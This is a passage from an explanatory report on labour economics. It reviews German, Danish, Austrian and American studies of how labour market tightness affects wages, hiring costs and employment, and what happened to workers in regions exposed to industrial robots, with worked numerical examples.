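These estimates are of limited use for studying automation because their design tries to remove the effects of nationwide changes in an occupation's productivity, and new technologies cause such changes. Accounting software, warehouse scanners and language models arrive in every region at about the same time and change what an hour of work is worth.

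The theory behind the estimates separates the two influences. In search-and-matching models, where firms pay to advertise posts and workers take time to find them, a worker and a firm bargain over the gain from working together. Hoeck (2022), in *Wage Effects of Labor Market Tightness*, a working paper from the Danish central bank, derives the resulting wage for each occupation and firm:

wage = (1 − b) × z + b × (y + c × θ)

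Here z is what the worker gets when out of work, b is the worker's bargaining power, y is the value of what the worker produces, c is the cost of keeping a vacancy open and θ is tightness. The term c × θ is what firms spend on vacancies per job seeker. It raises the wage because a worker who can easily find another job can refuse a poor offer. Economists call this relationship between tightness and the wage the wage-setting curve, and its slope is b × c.

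In a made-up example, a clerk produces €150 of output a day and would have €100 a day if unemployed. Keeping a vacancy open costs the firm €60 a day, the clerk's bargaining power is 0.1, and labour market tightness is 0.5, meaning one vacancy for every two job seekers. The wage is 0.9 × €100 + 0.1 × (€150 + 0.5 × €60) = €108 a day. If software raises the clerk's output to €180 and tightness doesn't change, the wage rises to €111. But firms also advertise more jobs when clerks are more productive, and if tightness reaches 0.8, the wage is €112.80. Of the €4.80 increase, €3 comes directly from productivity and €1.80 from tightness. Hoeck explains that economists have to hold productivity constant to find the effect of tightness. The resulting elasticity covers only the €1.80.

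Using the instrument on a technology shock without this correction will give a badly wrong answer. Suppose translation software halves tightness for translators in every region and their pay falls by 5 per cent relative to other occupations. The instrument predicts the halving almost perfectly, because the other regions went through it too. Dividing the fall in log pay by the fall in log tightness gives an elasticity of 0.074, more than six times the German upper bound. But most of the fall in pay would come from customers paying less per page, not from the number of translators looking for work.

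The estimated effect of tightness on wages can also have the wrong sign. When software took over the easy tasks of American accounting clerks, employment shrank and pay rose. If firms advertise fewer of these jobs, measured tightness falls while pay goes up. The register lowers measured tightness further because its job seekers in that occupation still include clerks who no longer qualify for the work. Employers may therefore struggle to find suitable clerks while the data show plenty of them.

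The elasticity can still be used to estimate how much automation lowers pay by weakening workers' bargaining position. If automation halves the number of vacancies per job seeker in an occupation, this effect alone should lower pay by between 0.3 and 0.8 per cent. If pay falls much further, either most of the fall has another cause or the German estimate does not apply to that occupation.

### Denmark and Austria

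Estimates from Danish data are similar, though the method differs. Hoeck treats the whole of Denmark as one market for each occupation and builds a tightness measure for every firm from the occupations it employs. If 60 per cent of a firm's staff are clerks and 40 per cent drivers, and log tightness rises by 0.2 for clerks and 0.5 for drivers, the firm's measure rises by 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. This shift-share design combines nationwide changes in tightness with each firm's earlier mix of occupations. A single firm is too small to move national tightness, so its own pay policy cannot distort the measure, but pay changes that affect an occupation across all firms can.

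Hoeck estimates that the elasticity of wages with respect to tightness (vacancies per job seeker) in Denmark over 2013 to 2018 is 0.010 from one year to the next and 0.017 over five years. It rises to about 0.02 when job seekers include employed people who are looking for another job. The larger five-year figure is consistent with firms adjusting wages slowly, which suggests that year-to-year estimates are on the low side. But average tightness in the data halves between 2017 and 2018, from 0.18 to 0.09, while real pay rises by 2 per cent. If the fall in tightness reflects a change in how the job portal recorded vacancies, and the change affected some occupations more than others, it distorts every five-year estimate, because they all end in 2018.

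Hoeck also reports the effect of productivity separately. A 10 per cent rise in the productivity typical of a firm's occupations is associated with pay that is about 0.5 per cent higher after one year and 0.9 per cent higher after five. For a 10 per cent rise in the firm's own value added per worker, pay is 0.04 and 0.2 per cent higher. Hoeck explains the difference by saying that a gain shared by a whole occupation also improves the offers workers could get elsewhere, while a gain in one firm does not. If so, a technology that spreads through an occupation should move pay more than one that a single firm buys. These figures are a rough guide at best, since value added per worker also rises when a firm raises its prices.

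*Do Tight Labor Markets Pay Off for the Unemployed?* (Brunner and Vogtenhuber, 2025) estimates how tightness affects the wages of people starting new jobs in Austria. It uses administrative data for 2011 to 2022 and an instrument that combines occupational and regional differences in tightness. The elasticity of entry wages is 0.015, almost the same as the German figure for new hires, but it reaches 0.075 in the occupations where workers are scarcest. The German study tested for a similar increase and found none, but it pooled all workers, most of whom were not changing jobs. It is quite possible that scarcity hardly affects pay until an employer has almost nobody to choose from.

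A second Austrian study comes closer to a pure change in supply. Ziegler (2026), in *Labor Market Tightness and Hiring Outcomes*, links 1.2 million vacancies filled from 2002 to 2019 to the workers hired. When a firm dismisses much of its staff, nearby employers in the same sector suddenly receive more applications, and Ziegler uses these layoffs as an instrument. Each additional application in the first week lowers the starting wage by 0.45 per cent. The average vacancy gets 5.6 such applications, so one more is an 18 per cent increase, which implies an elasticity of about 0.025 in absolute value. If applications per vacancy rise in proportion to job seekers per vacancy, this is slightly above the other estimates.

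Mass layoffs might also signal that a whole sector is in trouble, in which case other firms would cut pay anyway. Ziegler tests this with layoffs that happened seven to twelve months after a firm posted its vacancy and finds no significant effect on wages. The size of the wage effect is less certain. It drops to 0.14 per cent, no longer distinguishable from zero, if the instrument includes smaller layoffs, of 10 per cent of staff or more. With layoffs of at least half the staff, it is 0.86 per cent.

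Ziegler's result also differs from the German one on who is affected. In Austria, extra applicants barely change the lowest starting wages, but each additional application lowers those above the median by about 1 per cent. Collective agreements set a minimum for nearly every Austrian job, so employers with many applicants cannot offer less at the bottom. This explains the Austrian pattern but not why scarcity should help low-paid Germans ten times as much as the average worker, which is another reason to treat the German figure with care.

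### A flat wage-setting curve

Macroeconomists who build search-and-matching models have to choose a value for the slope b × c, usually without direct evidence. The register estimates provide some, but they have to be converted because the model works in levels and the regressions in logs. For the German upper bound, multiplying 0.0113 by the 2012 daily wage of €106.25, then dividing by tightness of 0.24 and by value added per worker of about €156 a day, gives 0.032. At that upper bound, one more vacancy per job seeker would raise the daily wage by 3.2 per cent of daily value added per worker, or about €5.

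| Source of the slope | Bargaining power b | Vacancy cost c | Slope b × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Shimer's model of 2005 | 0.72 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| Marcus Hagedorn and Iourii Manovskii's model of 2008 | 0.052 | 0.584 | 0.030 |
| Danish registers, Hoeck | – | – | 0.032 |
| German registers, Börschlein and colleagues | – | – | 0.013 to 0.032 |

Shimer's value is about five times the highest register estimate. The agreement with Hagedorn and Manovskii depends on the year used for the conversion. With 2022 tightness and wages and the same value added, the German upper bound gives a slope of about 0.015, which would be even further from Shimer's value.

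The slope determines how much a change in labour demand affects pay and how much it affects jobs. If the curve is steep, a fall in productivity soon lowers wages, so firms keep recruiting. If it is flat, wages hardly react and firms cut vacancies instead. Hoeck notes that a flat curve alone does not make these models reproduce the observed swings in unemployment, so other features of the labour market must contribute. But the German evidence does point to a larger response in jobs than in pay. In *Labor Demand on a Tight Leash*, Bossler and Popp (2024) estimate that a doubling of tightness reduces firms' employment by 5 per cent, while the wage estimates imply that it raises pay by less than 1 per cent.

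## How does a tight labour market change hiring, and why does one firm's shock differ from an economy-wide one?

Jobs respond more than pay partly because employers have to search longer and spend more to find someone suitable when there are fewer job seekers per vacancy. Bossler and Popp added this recruiting cost to the standard model of a firm's demand for labour and estimated its effect on nearly all German workplaces from 2012 to 2019. The cost depends on how many other firms are hiring at the same time, so a shock to one firm has a different effect from a shock to all firms.

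### The cost of one more worker

In the model, a firm keeps hiring until the last worker brings in just enough money to cover what that worker costs:

P × Y_L = W + (δ + r) × C

P is the price of the firm's product and Y_L is the output that one more worker adds, so the left side is the money that worker brings in each year. W is the annual wage and C is the one-off cost of making a hire. δ is the share of workers who leave each year, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profit. The firm has to earn back the cost of a hire before the worker leaves, so a hire costs more per year where people leave sooner. Bossler and Popp calculate from the registers that δ is 0.331, and they use a value of 0.15 for r, taken from business surveys. A firm therefore has to recover about 48 per cent of the hiring cost each year.

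Suppose a clerk earns €40,000 a year and a firm spends €10,000 to find one. To be worth hiring, the clerk must bring in at least €40,000 + 0.481 × €10,000 = €44,810 a year. Bossler and Popp use a Swiss estimate that search costs rise by 0.47 per cent when tightness, the number of vacancies per job seeker, rises by 1 per cent. If tightness doubles, the search costs about €13,800, and the clerk must bring in about €46,650. If a firm's tenth clerk brings in €45,500 and leaves, the firm would have hired a replacement before tightness doubled but now leaves the post empty, even though the wage is the same.

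### How a shift-share design works

A plain regression would miss this effect, because a firm that wins orders hires more people and its market also becomes tighter. In the German data, workplaces where tightness rose faster actually grew slightly faster. Bossler and Popp therefore need changes in tightness that the firm's own success did not cause, and they use a shift-share design to find them, as Hoeck did for Danish firms. The nationwide changes in each occupation are the shifts, and each firm's earlier mix of occupations gives the shares:

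Z(i,t) = sum over occupations o of share(i,o) × change(o,t)

Here share(i,o) is the part of firm i's workforce that worked in occupation o in 1999, or in the firm's first year if it opened later, and change(o,t) is the nationwide change in that occupation over the two years to t. Bossler and Popp calculate Z three times, once each for the change in log wages, log vacancies and log job seekers.

Suppose a bakery had 70 per cent sales workers and 30 per cent bakers in 1999, and the nationwide figures moved as follows:

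| Occupation | Share in 1999 | Change in log vacancies | Change in log job seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales workers | 0.7 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Bakers | 0.3 | +0.50 | −0.20 |

The first bakery's vacancy instrument is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.29, and its job-seeker instrument is 0.7 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × (−0.20) = −0.13. For a rival with 30 per cent sales workers and 70 per cent bakers, the instruments are 0.41 and −0.17. Bossler and Popp find that a rise of 1 in the vacancy instrument raises a firm's log tightness by 0.452, and that a rise of 1 in the job-seeker instrument lowers it by 0.447. Log tightness is therefore predicted to rise by 0.189 for the first bakery and 0.261 for the rival, a gap of 0.072. If the rival's employment grows by 0.36 percentage points less than the first bakery's, the elasticity of employment with respect to tightness is −0.0036 ÷ 0.072 = −0.05.

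The shares must come from an earlier period because a bakery that cannot find bakers may switch to frozen dough and employ fewer of them. Its current mix of staff would then already reflect the shortage of bakers.

### Two ways the design can be valid

The design gives the right answer if the old shares are unrelated to anything else that changes the firms' demand for workers. In the example, this means that firms with many bakers in 1999 would have grown as fast as firms with many sales workers if tightness had stayed the same. The assumption fails if supermarkets have been taking customers from the kind of bakery that employs many bakers.

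It also gives the right answer if the national shifts are unrelated to those other influences, even when the shares are not. For example, vacancies per job seeker may rise because many bakers retire, or fall because refugees trained as bakers arrive, and neither event has much to do with bakeries' sales. But if accounting software lets offices manage with fewer clerks, national vacancies for clerks fall, and firms that had many clerks in 1999 cut jobs for the same reason. Tightness and employment then fall together, which makes labour scarcity look less harmful to employment than it is.

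To see which condition is more plausible, Bossler and Popp identify the occupations that drive their estimates. Five occupations, including hairdressers, cooks and medical assistants, make up 44.5 per cent of the total weight in the wage estimates, and the periods around the 2015 minimum wage matter most. Parliament's decision to raise pay in these occupations is a good example of a shift that firms' own demand did not cause.

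The case is weaker for tightness. Sales workers carry by far the largest weight, which Bossler and Popp attribute to sales jobs following the business cycle. Because the business cycle is itself a change in demand, the design depends more on the shares being unrelated to other influences. Two checks support this assumption. The shares of the most influential occupations had little relation to firms' investment or business expectations. The results also barely change when each industry or each region has its own year effects, which absorb booms and technologies that affect a whole industry. A technology that affects one occupation in every industry could still distort the estimate, but it would probably make the fall in employment look too small.

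### How many fewer people firms employ

With the instruments, the effect of tightness on employment changes sign, and the effect of wages becomes five times as large.

| Percentage change in a firm's full-time employment when | Plain regression | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| tightness rises by 1 per cent | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| wages rise by 1 per cent | −0.14 | −0.73 |

The standard error of the tightness estimate is only 0.002, but it does not account for the risk that the study's design is wrong. The estimate is similar for part-time workers, at −0.04, and when the measure of tightness includes vacancies and job seekers in related occupations. These results come from the March 2024 version of the study. The labour-relations journal *ILR Review* published the study in 2026, according to Martin Popp's IAB staff page.

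Bossler and Popp multiply the elasticity by 100 to get a 5 per cent fall in employment when tightness doubles. With the log change, as in the wage estimates, the fall is about 3.5 per cent. German workplaces employed 32.9 million people in 2012 and 36.7 million in 2019. Bossler and Popp calculate that these workplaces would have employed 1.1 million more without the rise in tightness, but the log change also lowers this figure, to nearer 0.8 million.

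Bossler and Popp measure how much more each firm pays than others would pay the same person. By this measure, the effect of tightness is nearly three times as large in the better-paying half of firms as in the other half. The better-paying firms were expanding over the period, so the scarcity of workers seems to have slowed their growth rather than made them shrink.

Firms also lowered their requirements slightly. The doubling of tightness raised the share of low-skilled workers in the average firm by 0.3 percentage points, from 6.4 per cent.

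### Are hiring costs really that large?

A 1 per cent rise in labour market tightness reduces employment about a fourteenth as much as a 1 per cent rise in wages. In the model, it therefore also raises the cost of a worker by about a fourteenth as much. Bossler and Popp calculate from this ratio that search costs equal 43 per cent of a year's pay, or about €17,000 for the clerk on €40,000.

Surveys of employers give much lower figures. Bossler and Popp cite surveys in which a hire costs 20 to 30 per cent of a year's pay in total, including training. Linckh, Mühlemann and Pfeifer (2024), in *Beggars cannot be choosers*, use linked German data and find that firms incur only 16 per cent of hiring costs before signing the contract. Together, these figures put search costs at 3 to 5 per cent of a year's pay, about a tenth of what the model implies.

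Bossler and Popp reply that surveys ask only about successful searches, so they miss the cost of failed ones and the fixed cost of a personnel department. This may explain part of the gap, but their assumption that training costs do not depend on tightness may also contribute. According to *Beggars cannot be choosers*, firms in tighter markets hire people of lower general ability relative to their existing staff, and these hires take longer to settle in and receive more informal training. If tightness raises training costs too, the extra cost is wrongly included in the model's search costs. The 43 per cent would then be too high, but the employment estimate would not change, because it does not depend on how hiring costs are split between search and training.

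### From one firm to the whole economy

If a single firm raises pay by 1 per cent, it reduces employment by about 0.7 per cent. If all firms have to raise pay by 1 per cent, Bossler and Popp estimate that total employment falls by only about 0.5 per cent. When many firms cut hiring at once, there are fewer vacancies and more job seekers, so recruiting becomes cheaper for everyone and some firms hire people they would not otherwise have hired. Economists call this effect of one firm's hiring decisions on other firms' hiring costs a search externality.

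To measure how strongly tightness responds, Bossler and Popp compare 51 German commuting zones. They find that when a zone's full-time employment rises by 1 per cent, its tightness rises by 9.3 per cent. For a general pay rise of 1 per cent, the adjustment then goes through these steps, using the slightly different elasticities they estimate from hourly pay:

1. Firms cut employment by 0.71 per cent.
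2. Tightness falls by 0.71 × 9.3 = 6.6 per cent.
3. Cheaper recruiting raises employment by 6.6 × 0.048 = 0.32 per cent.
4. The extra hiring raises tightness again, and employment falls by 0.14 per cent.

The steps go on, each a little under half the size of the previous change in employment, and the total approaches a limit:

whole-economy elasticity = −0.71 ÷ (1 + 9.3 × 0.048) = −0.49

The feedback therefore cancels about 31 per cent of the initial fall. Sampling error in the 9.3 alone gives a range of 26 to 35 per cent. The estimate may also be too high for the long run, because the model describes a steady state in which firms advertise only to replace people who leave, while regions where employment is growing also advertise new posts. Some of the rise in tightness would disappear once growth stops.

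Bossler and Popp cite a study of American cities by Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand that suggests stronger feedback than the German figure. In that study, a 10 per cent rise in the employment rate reduced employment by about 20 per cent. Feedback that strong would cancel about two-thirds of the initial fall. The two results are hard to compare because the American study follows cities over decades and uses the employment rate as a stand-in for tightness, but the German figure may well be too low for adjustments that take ten years.

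### When one industry automates

Bossler and Popp argue that this feedback works the same way whatever made firms want fewer workers. Suppose a region has 100,000 full-time jobs, 10,000 of them in warehouses, and new machines lead the warehouses to cut 1,000 jobs. That is 1 per cent of the region's jobs, so recruiting becomes easier. Using the German estimates, firms in the region then add about 310 jobs, some 280 of them outside the warehouses, which leaves a final loss of about 690.

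Comparing the warehouses with other local firms would overstate the total job loss, because those firms gain from the layoffs. Employment falls by 9.7 per cent in the warehouses and rises by 0.3 per cent elsewhere, a gap of 10 percentage points. Multiplying this gap by the 10,000 warehouse jobs gives a loss of 1,000, almost 50 per cent more than the true total. The comparison does correctly measure the effect of automation on the warehouses relative to other firms. Studies that compare whole regions, like the research on industrial robots, include the jobs that other local firms add.

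The 31 per cent is an average for all kinds of worker, and the warehouse example assumes that other firms can use the people who lose their jobs. A hospital that needs nurses gains little from a larger supply of forklift drivers. If language models reduce the demand for translators in every industry at once, few employers will be looking for translators, however cheap it becomes to recruit them. The calculation also leaves out changes in customers' spending. Cheaper warehousing may increase sales and so create jobs, while people who lose their jobs spend less in local shops.

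### How much does better pay speed up hiring?

Austrian records suggest that a firm struggling to find workers can shorten its search only a little by offering higher pay. Mueller and colleagues study vacancies that employers registered with the Austrian public employment service between 1997 and 2014. The service records the date the firm wants the job to start and the date it fills the post. When the service arranges the hire, it also records who got the job, which lets the researchers link about 800,000 vacancies to the new employees' earnings histories.

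Better-paid jobs fill faster when Mueller and colleagues compare jobs in the same detailed occupation, and also when they compare different hires of the same person. Without these controls, pay that is 10 per cent higher goes with a vacancy that lasts about 2 per cent longer in the 2020 working paper. This mostly reflects who gets the job, since an experienced engineer is harder to find than a kitchen helper and earns more at any employer.

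They then split each starting wage into three parts:

log starting wage = worker's part + establishment's part + remainder

The worker's part of a starting wage is what the person tends to earn at any employer, and the establishment's part is how much more or less the workplace pays than others would pay the same person. The remainder belongs to the particular job. Vacancies last longer when the worker's part is high and fill faster when the establishment's part is high. The remainder has only a slight effect, with an elasticity of −0.03 in the working paper. In the version published in 2024, Mueller and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of vacancy duration is −0.21 with respect to the establishment's part and −0.07 with respect to the whole starting wage.

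An establishment that pays everyone 10 per cent more than its competitors would therefore fill a vacancy about 2 per cent sooner, which saves about half a day on a post that stays open for four weeks. These elasticities may understate how much a raise would help, because firms may offer more from the start for posts they expect to be hard to fill.

How fast a firm fills its vacancies depends much less on pay than on other differences between firms. In the working paper, establishments that hire 90 people a month for every 100 they employ fill vacancies 47 per cent faster than those that hire 10. Differences in starting pay account for 1 percentage point or less of that gap. The fast-growing firms probably search harder or accept a wider range of applicants. If pay does so little to speed up hiring, it makes sense that German firms in tight markets employ fewer people rather than offer much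 higher wages.

Austrian employers register 57 per cent of all vacancies with the service, but only about one in three of those that require a degree. The findings are therefore less informative about the professional office jobs that generative AI affects most.

### Applicants after a mass layoff

Ziegler's study of Austrian layoffs offers more direct evidence of the search externality, and also finds that extra applicants lower starting pay. Ziegler measures applications by the referrals that the public employment service makes to each vacancy. Because employers with popular jobs attract more applicants anyway, the study relies on the extra applicants that nearby employers receive after mass layoffs at other firms.

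Ziegler finds that when firms have more applicants, they fill vacancies faster and the people they hire stay longer. So when one firm dismisses workers, hiring becomes easier for others, as Bossler and Popp's model assumes. The model leaves out the saving from longer stays, because it treats the share of workers who leave each year as fixed. In the earlier example, where finding a clerk costs €10,000, a fall in that share from 33 to 30 per cent would save the firm €300 a year per clerk.

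The same layoffs also mean more competition among job seekers for each post. Brunner and Vogtenhuber find that in Austria a 1 per cent rise in tightness raises an unemployed person's chance of finding a job within three months by 0.109 percentage points. If this also holds for large changes, halving tightness would lower that chance by about 7.6 percentage points. Their estimated elasticity of entry wages with respect to tightness is 0.015, so the same change would lower the pay of those who do find a job by about 1 per cent. Research on automation that covers only the wages of people in work would therefore miss most of the harm that a weaker labour market does to job seekers.

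## What happened to workers in German regions exposed to industrial robots?

Between 1994 and 2014, German regions whose industries bought many robots lost factory jobs but gained about as many jobs in services. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) show this in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, using register data on nearly all private-sector employees. They then use workers' employment histories to find out who lost and who gained.

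### Measuring a region's exposure

The registers do not record robots. The International Federation of Robotics surveys suppliers every year and counts robots by country and industry. It includes only machines that work without an operator and that firms can reprogram for different manual tasks, such as welding or packing, so a conveyor belt does not count. Dauth and colleagues assign each industry's new robots to Germany's 402 districts according to where that industry's workers were in 1994:

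exposure(r) = sum over industries j of [workers(j,r) ÷ workers(r)] × [new robots(j) ÷ workers(j)]

This is a shift-share design, like the one Bossler and Popp use for firms, but with a region's mix of industries in place of a firm's mix of occupations. Suppose the car industry installs 100 new robots per 1,000 workers and every other industry installs one per 1,000. A region with 20 per cent of its workers in car plants has an exposure of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8 robots per 1,000 workers. A region with 2 per cent has an exposure of about 3.

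The German car industry added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers. A few car-making regions raise the average exposure across regions to 4.6, which is higher than the exposure of three-quarters of them. The most exposed are Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi respectively have plants.

The formula assumes that robots are spread evenly across an industry's workers, but *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, which uses plant data for 2014 to 2018, reports that few plants use robots and a small number own most of them. The estimates therefore describe regions that had robot-buying industries, whether or not the local plants bought any robots.

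If orders for German cars boomed, carmakers would buy robots and hire workers at the same time, and robots would seem to create jobs. Dauth and colleagues therefore use robot growth in the same industries in seven other European countries as the instrument, combined with each region's industry mix in 1984 (1994 in the east). French and Swedish carmakers buy more robots when robots get better at building cars, but hardly in response to higher sales at German carmakers. The instrument does not remove the effect of worldwide changes in demand for cars. In their online appendix, Dauth and colleagues report almost the same results from regressions without the instrument, so purely German shocks probably matter little.

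### Jobs and pay in exposed regions

The table shows how one additional robot per 1,000 workers changes a region's labour market over the 20 years, relative to other regions.

| | Manufacturing | Other sectors, mainly services | All sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs per additional robot | −1.7 | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Employment growth, percentage points | −0.47 | +0.72 | +0.07 |
| Average daily wage, per cent | −0.11 | +0.09 | −0.04 |

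The second row measures growth relative to each sector's own size, so its figures do not sum to the total, but the job counts do. Dauth and colleagues calculate these counts from the number of jobs per resident. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowers manufacturing jobs by 0.0479 per 100 residents. German regions had about 0.28 insured jobs per resident in 1994, so 1,000 workers correspond to about 3,570 residents, and each robot to a loss of 3,570 × 0.000479 = 1.7 manufacturing jobs. In a 2017 draft, *German Robots*, they estimated a loss of two.

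A region at the 75th percentile of exposure has 3.1 more robots per 1,000 workers than one at the 25th. Those extra robots lowered its manufacturing employment growth by about 1.4 percentage points. Manufacturing employment fell by 9.7 per cent in the average region, so robots were a modest part of the decline in most regions.

Jobs and pay moved in the same direction within each sector, as they do after a labour-demand shock. If service firms had hired more only because former factory workers were easier to recruit, service pay should have fallen, but it rose slightly. Nearly 90 per cent of the employment gain came from business services, such as IT, cleaning and security, and hardly any from restaurants or hairdressers. The most likely explanation is that manufacturers bought more services from local firms.

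Some of this may only reflect how jobs are classified, however. If a car plant replaces its own cleaners with a contractor, the statistics show a loss in manufacturing and a gain in services, although the number of cleaners is the same. In the employment biographies, people who worked in manufacturing in 1994 did not move into local services more often in exposed regions than elsewhere, so plants were not transferring existing staff to contractors in large numbers. Plants could still have outsourced the work when staff retired.

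### Who lost and who gained

Dauth and colleagues group everyone employed in a region in 2014 by what they were doing in 1994. The next table shows how much each group contributes, in percentage points, to the change in employment growth per additional robot.

| In 1994 the person was | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| at the same plant as in 2014 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| at another plant in the same sector | −0.25 | −0.04 |
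| not yet in the labour market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| in the same region, in the other sector | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| in another region | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| not employed | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

Workers already in manufacturing account for only 0.08 points of the 0.47-point loss. Compared with less exposed regions, more of them stayed at their original plant, but fewer found a job at another factory. More than half the loss came from manufacturing plants recruiting fewer people who entered the labour market after 1994. Services recruited more of them. Workers from other regions account for over a quarter of the gain outside manufacturing (last column). Those regions may have lost workers as a result, so a net effect of zero in the regional comparison does not establish that the national effect was zero.

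The incumbents who stayed often changed jobs inside the plant. Three-quarters of the additional retention consists of people working in a different occupation from their 1994 occupation. Their new occupations tended to pay more, employ more graduates and involve less routine work. For example, a welder whose task a robot takes over might move to maintenance.

The effect on young people is harder to judge. For each additional robot per 1,000 workers in a region, the share of workers under 30 with a university degree grew by 0.11 percentage points more, and the share with an apprenticeship by 0.09 points less. Dauth and colleagues think that young people may even have benefited overall in the long run, but the data end in 2014, too early to tell whether later entrants to the labour market did.

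To measure individual losses, Dauth and colleagues also follow 720,562 people who worked in manufacturing in 1994. They compare workers in industries that later bought many robots with similar workers in industries that bought few. Over the next 20 years, a worker at the 75th percentile of exposure spent 171 more days with the original employer than a worker at the 25th percentile. The more exposed worker also earned about €3,360 less in total, or 8.7 per cent of one year's pay, but this difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

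Some occupations did much worse than this average. Machine operators lost about 41 per cent of a year's pay over 20 years, and workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. The estimates for managers and engineers are positive but small. The sample covers only people aged 22 to 44 who had been in their job for at least two years.

Dauth and colleagues conclude that workers who stayed at their plant gained from the robots through longer tenure and higher wages, but their earnings estimates support only the longer tenure. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers adds 8.4 days at the original employer (2.3 per cent of a year) and earnings there worth 2.1 per cent of a year's pay. The extra days alone would account for the extra earnings, with no rise in daily pay.

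### Robots or the car industry?

Car plants bought far more robots than other factories, so exposed regions are usually car-making regions. Anything else that happened to those regions after 1994 could look like an effect of robots.

To check whether exposed regions were already different at the start, Dauth and colleagues run balancing tests that relate each region's characteristics in 1994 to its later exposure. Exposed regions had more manufacturing and slightly higher incomes, but similar unemployment and education. The difference in income disappears once the regressions control for the mix of industries and workers. In western Germany, wages and unemployment in 1978 and 1984 also show no clear relation to later exposure.

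These tests cannot detect a shock that arrived later, so separating robots in the car industry from all other robots is more informative. One more car robot per 1,000 workers reduces manufacturing growth by 0.44 points and raises growth in the other sectors by 0.71 points. One more robot of any other kind per 1,000 workers reduces manufacturing growth by 0.47 points but raises growth in the other sectors by only 0.07. The gain in services therefore seems to depend on the car industry. Dauth and colleagues suggest that robots raised productivity most there, and that exports allowed carmakers to expand. It is also possible that German carmakers were simply successful in these years and would have bought more local services anyway.

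The usual method of calculating standard errors allows for correlation between nearby regions but treats distant ones as independent. Wolfsburg and Ingolstadt are far apart, yet a shock to the car industry affects both. Dauth and colleagues therefore also calculate standard errors that allow for correlation between regions with similar industries, following a method by Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales.

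| Effect on employment growth | Estimate | Usual standard error | Shift-share standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.47 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Other sectors | +0.72 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Incumbents staying at their plant | +0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Entrants to manufacturing | −0.25 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The retention of incumbents is the best-supported finding in the study. Economists normally treat an estimate as different from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error. With the stricter standard errors, the retention estimate still meets this threshold, but the loss in manufacturing and the gain elsewhere do not, and the loss for young entrants falls just short. Retention also appears clearly in the comparison of individual workers, and it is absent when Dauth and colleagues repeat that comparison for 1978 to 1994, before most of the robots arrived.

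The estimated loss in manufacturing also depends on the period studied. If the analysis stops in 2007, the loss shrinks from 0.47 to 0.13 points and is indistinguishable from zero. Either robots displaced workers slowly, or the financial crisis hit exposed regions harder for reasons unrelated to robots.

### Why the American result is so different

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) applied almost the same method to 722 American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to other zones. The fall in employment is equivalent to about six jobs per robot. Robots also make goods cheaper and raise profits in other regions. Acemoglu and Restrepo use a model to account for this and estimate a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot. That estimate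 depends on the model's assumptions, such as a 30 per cent cost saving from using robots.

The contrast between the German and American results remains a standard way to summarise the research, for example in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026). Sampling error probably does not explain it. Even with the wider of its two standard errors, the German net effect could range from a loss of four jobs per robot to a gain of between four and five, which excludes the American loss of six. The different end dates do not explain it either, because the German result is more favourable when the analysis stops in 2007.

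In the United States too, the car industry's share of employment explains much of the variation in robot exposure between zones (67 per cent). Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the effects of car robots and other robots separately, and find that both reduce total employment by similar amounts.

The American and German results differ most outside the factories. In the United States, exposed zones also lost jobs in construction, retail and personal services, which fits with laid-off workers spending less. German plants mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people, so fewer workers were laid off and cut their spending, and business services grew.

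Job protection may explain why German plants kept their staff. Dauth and colleagues split regions into two halves by the share of workers in trade unions. Robots raised retention twice as much in the more unionised half, where manufacturing job losses were 0.26 points, compared with 0.75 in the other half. The standard errors are too large to be sure that job losses differed between the halves, and unionised regions may differ in other ways.

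*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) links workers' employment histories to a plant survey covering robot use and works councils, which are elected bodies that can object to dismissals. Among production workers in plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, robots raised retention by around 4 percentage points, but only where there was a works council, so robots alone do not seem to make jobs more secure. Works councils made no difference where workers were scarce, since employers there had their own reasons to keep people.

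This affects how far the German result applies to other countries. Only about 40 per cent of German employees have a works council, and incumbent workers in a country without comparable protection would probably not fare as well. But job protection does not obviously explain why services grew, or why they grew mainly around car plants. Strong demand for German cars is at least as plausible an explanation for that part of the gap.

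Studies of individual plants also seem to contradict the finding about young workers. *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age* finds that no age group loses jobs at German plants that adopt robots, and that young workers fare best. Otto and Abraham (2025), in *Robotisation and Workforce Dynamics*, find that employment and pay rose with robot use between 2008 and 2017, though less for low-skilled and routine workers. Both results could hold if plants that use robots grow at the expense of competitors. Young people would then be losing openings at factories without robots, which studies of adopting plants leave out.

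### Vacancies and job seekers

Research on robots has little data on vacancies or job seekers. Dauth and colleagues count people in work and infer from the shortfall in new entrants that factories created fewer jobs. But the shortfall may have occurred because factories advertised fewer apprenticeships, or because fewer school-leavers applied as more of them went to university. Lower pay in manufacturing suggests weaker demand for workers, but that estimate is imprecise. A count of unfilled apprenticeships would help distinguish these explanations, since it should fall if factories advertised fewer and rise if fewer school-leavers applied.

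Findeisen and colleagues come closest to using such data. They use Bossler and Popp's measure of tightness to separate plants that would struggle to replace a worker from plants that would not, but they do not estimate how robots affect tightness itself. That would be difficult for most of the period that Dauth and colleagues study, because the German tightness series from Börschlein and colleagues begins only in 2010.

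## What happens to workers when their firm automates or their occupation shrinks?

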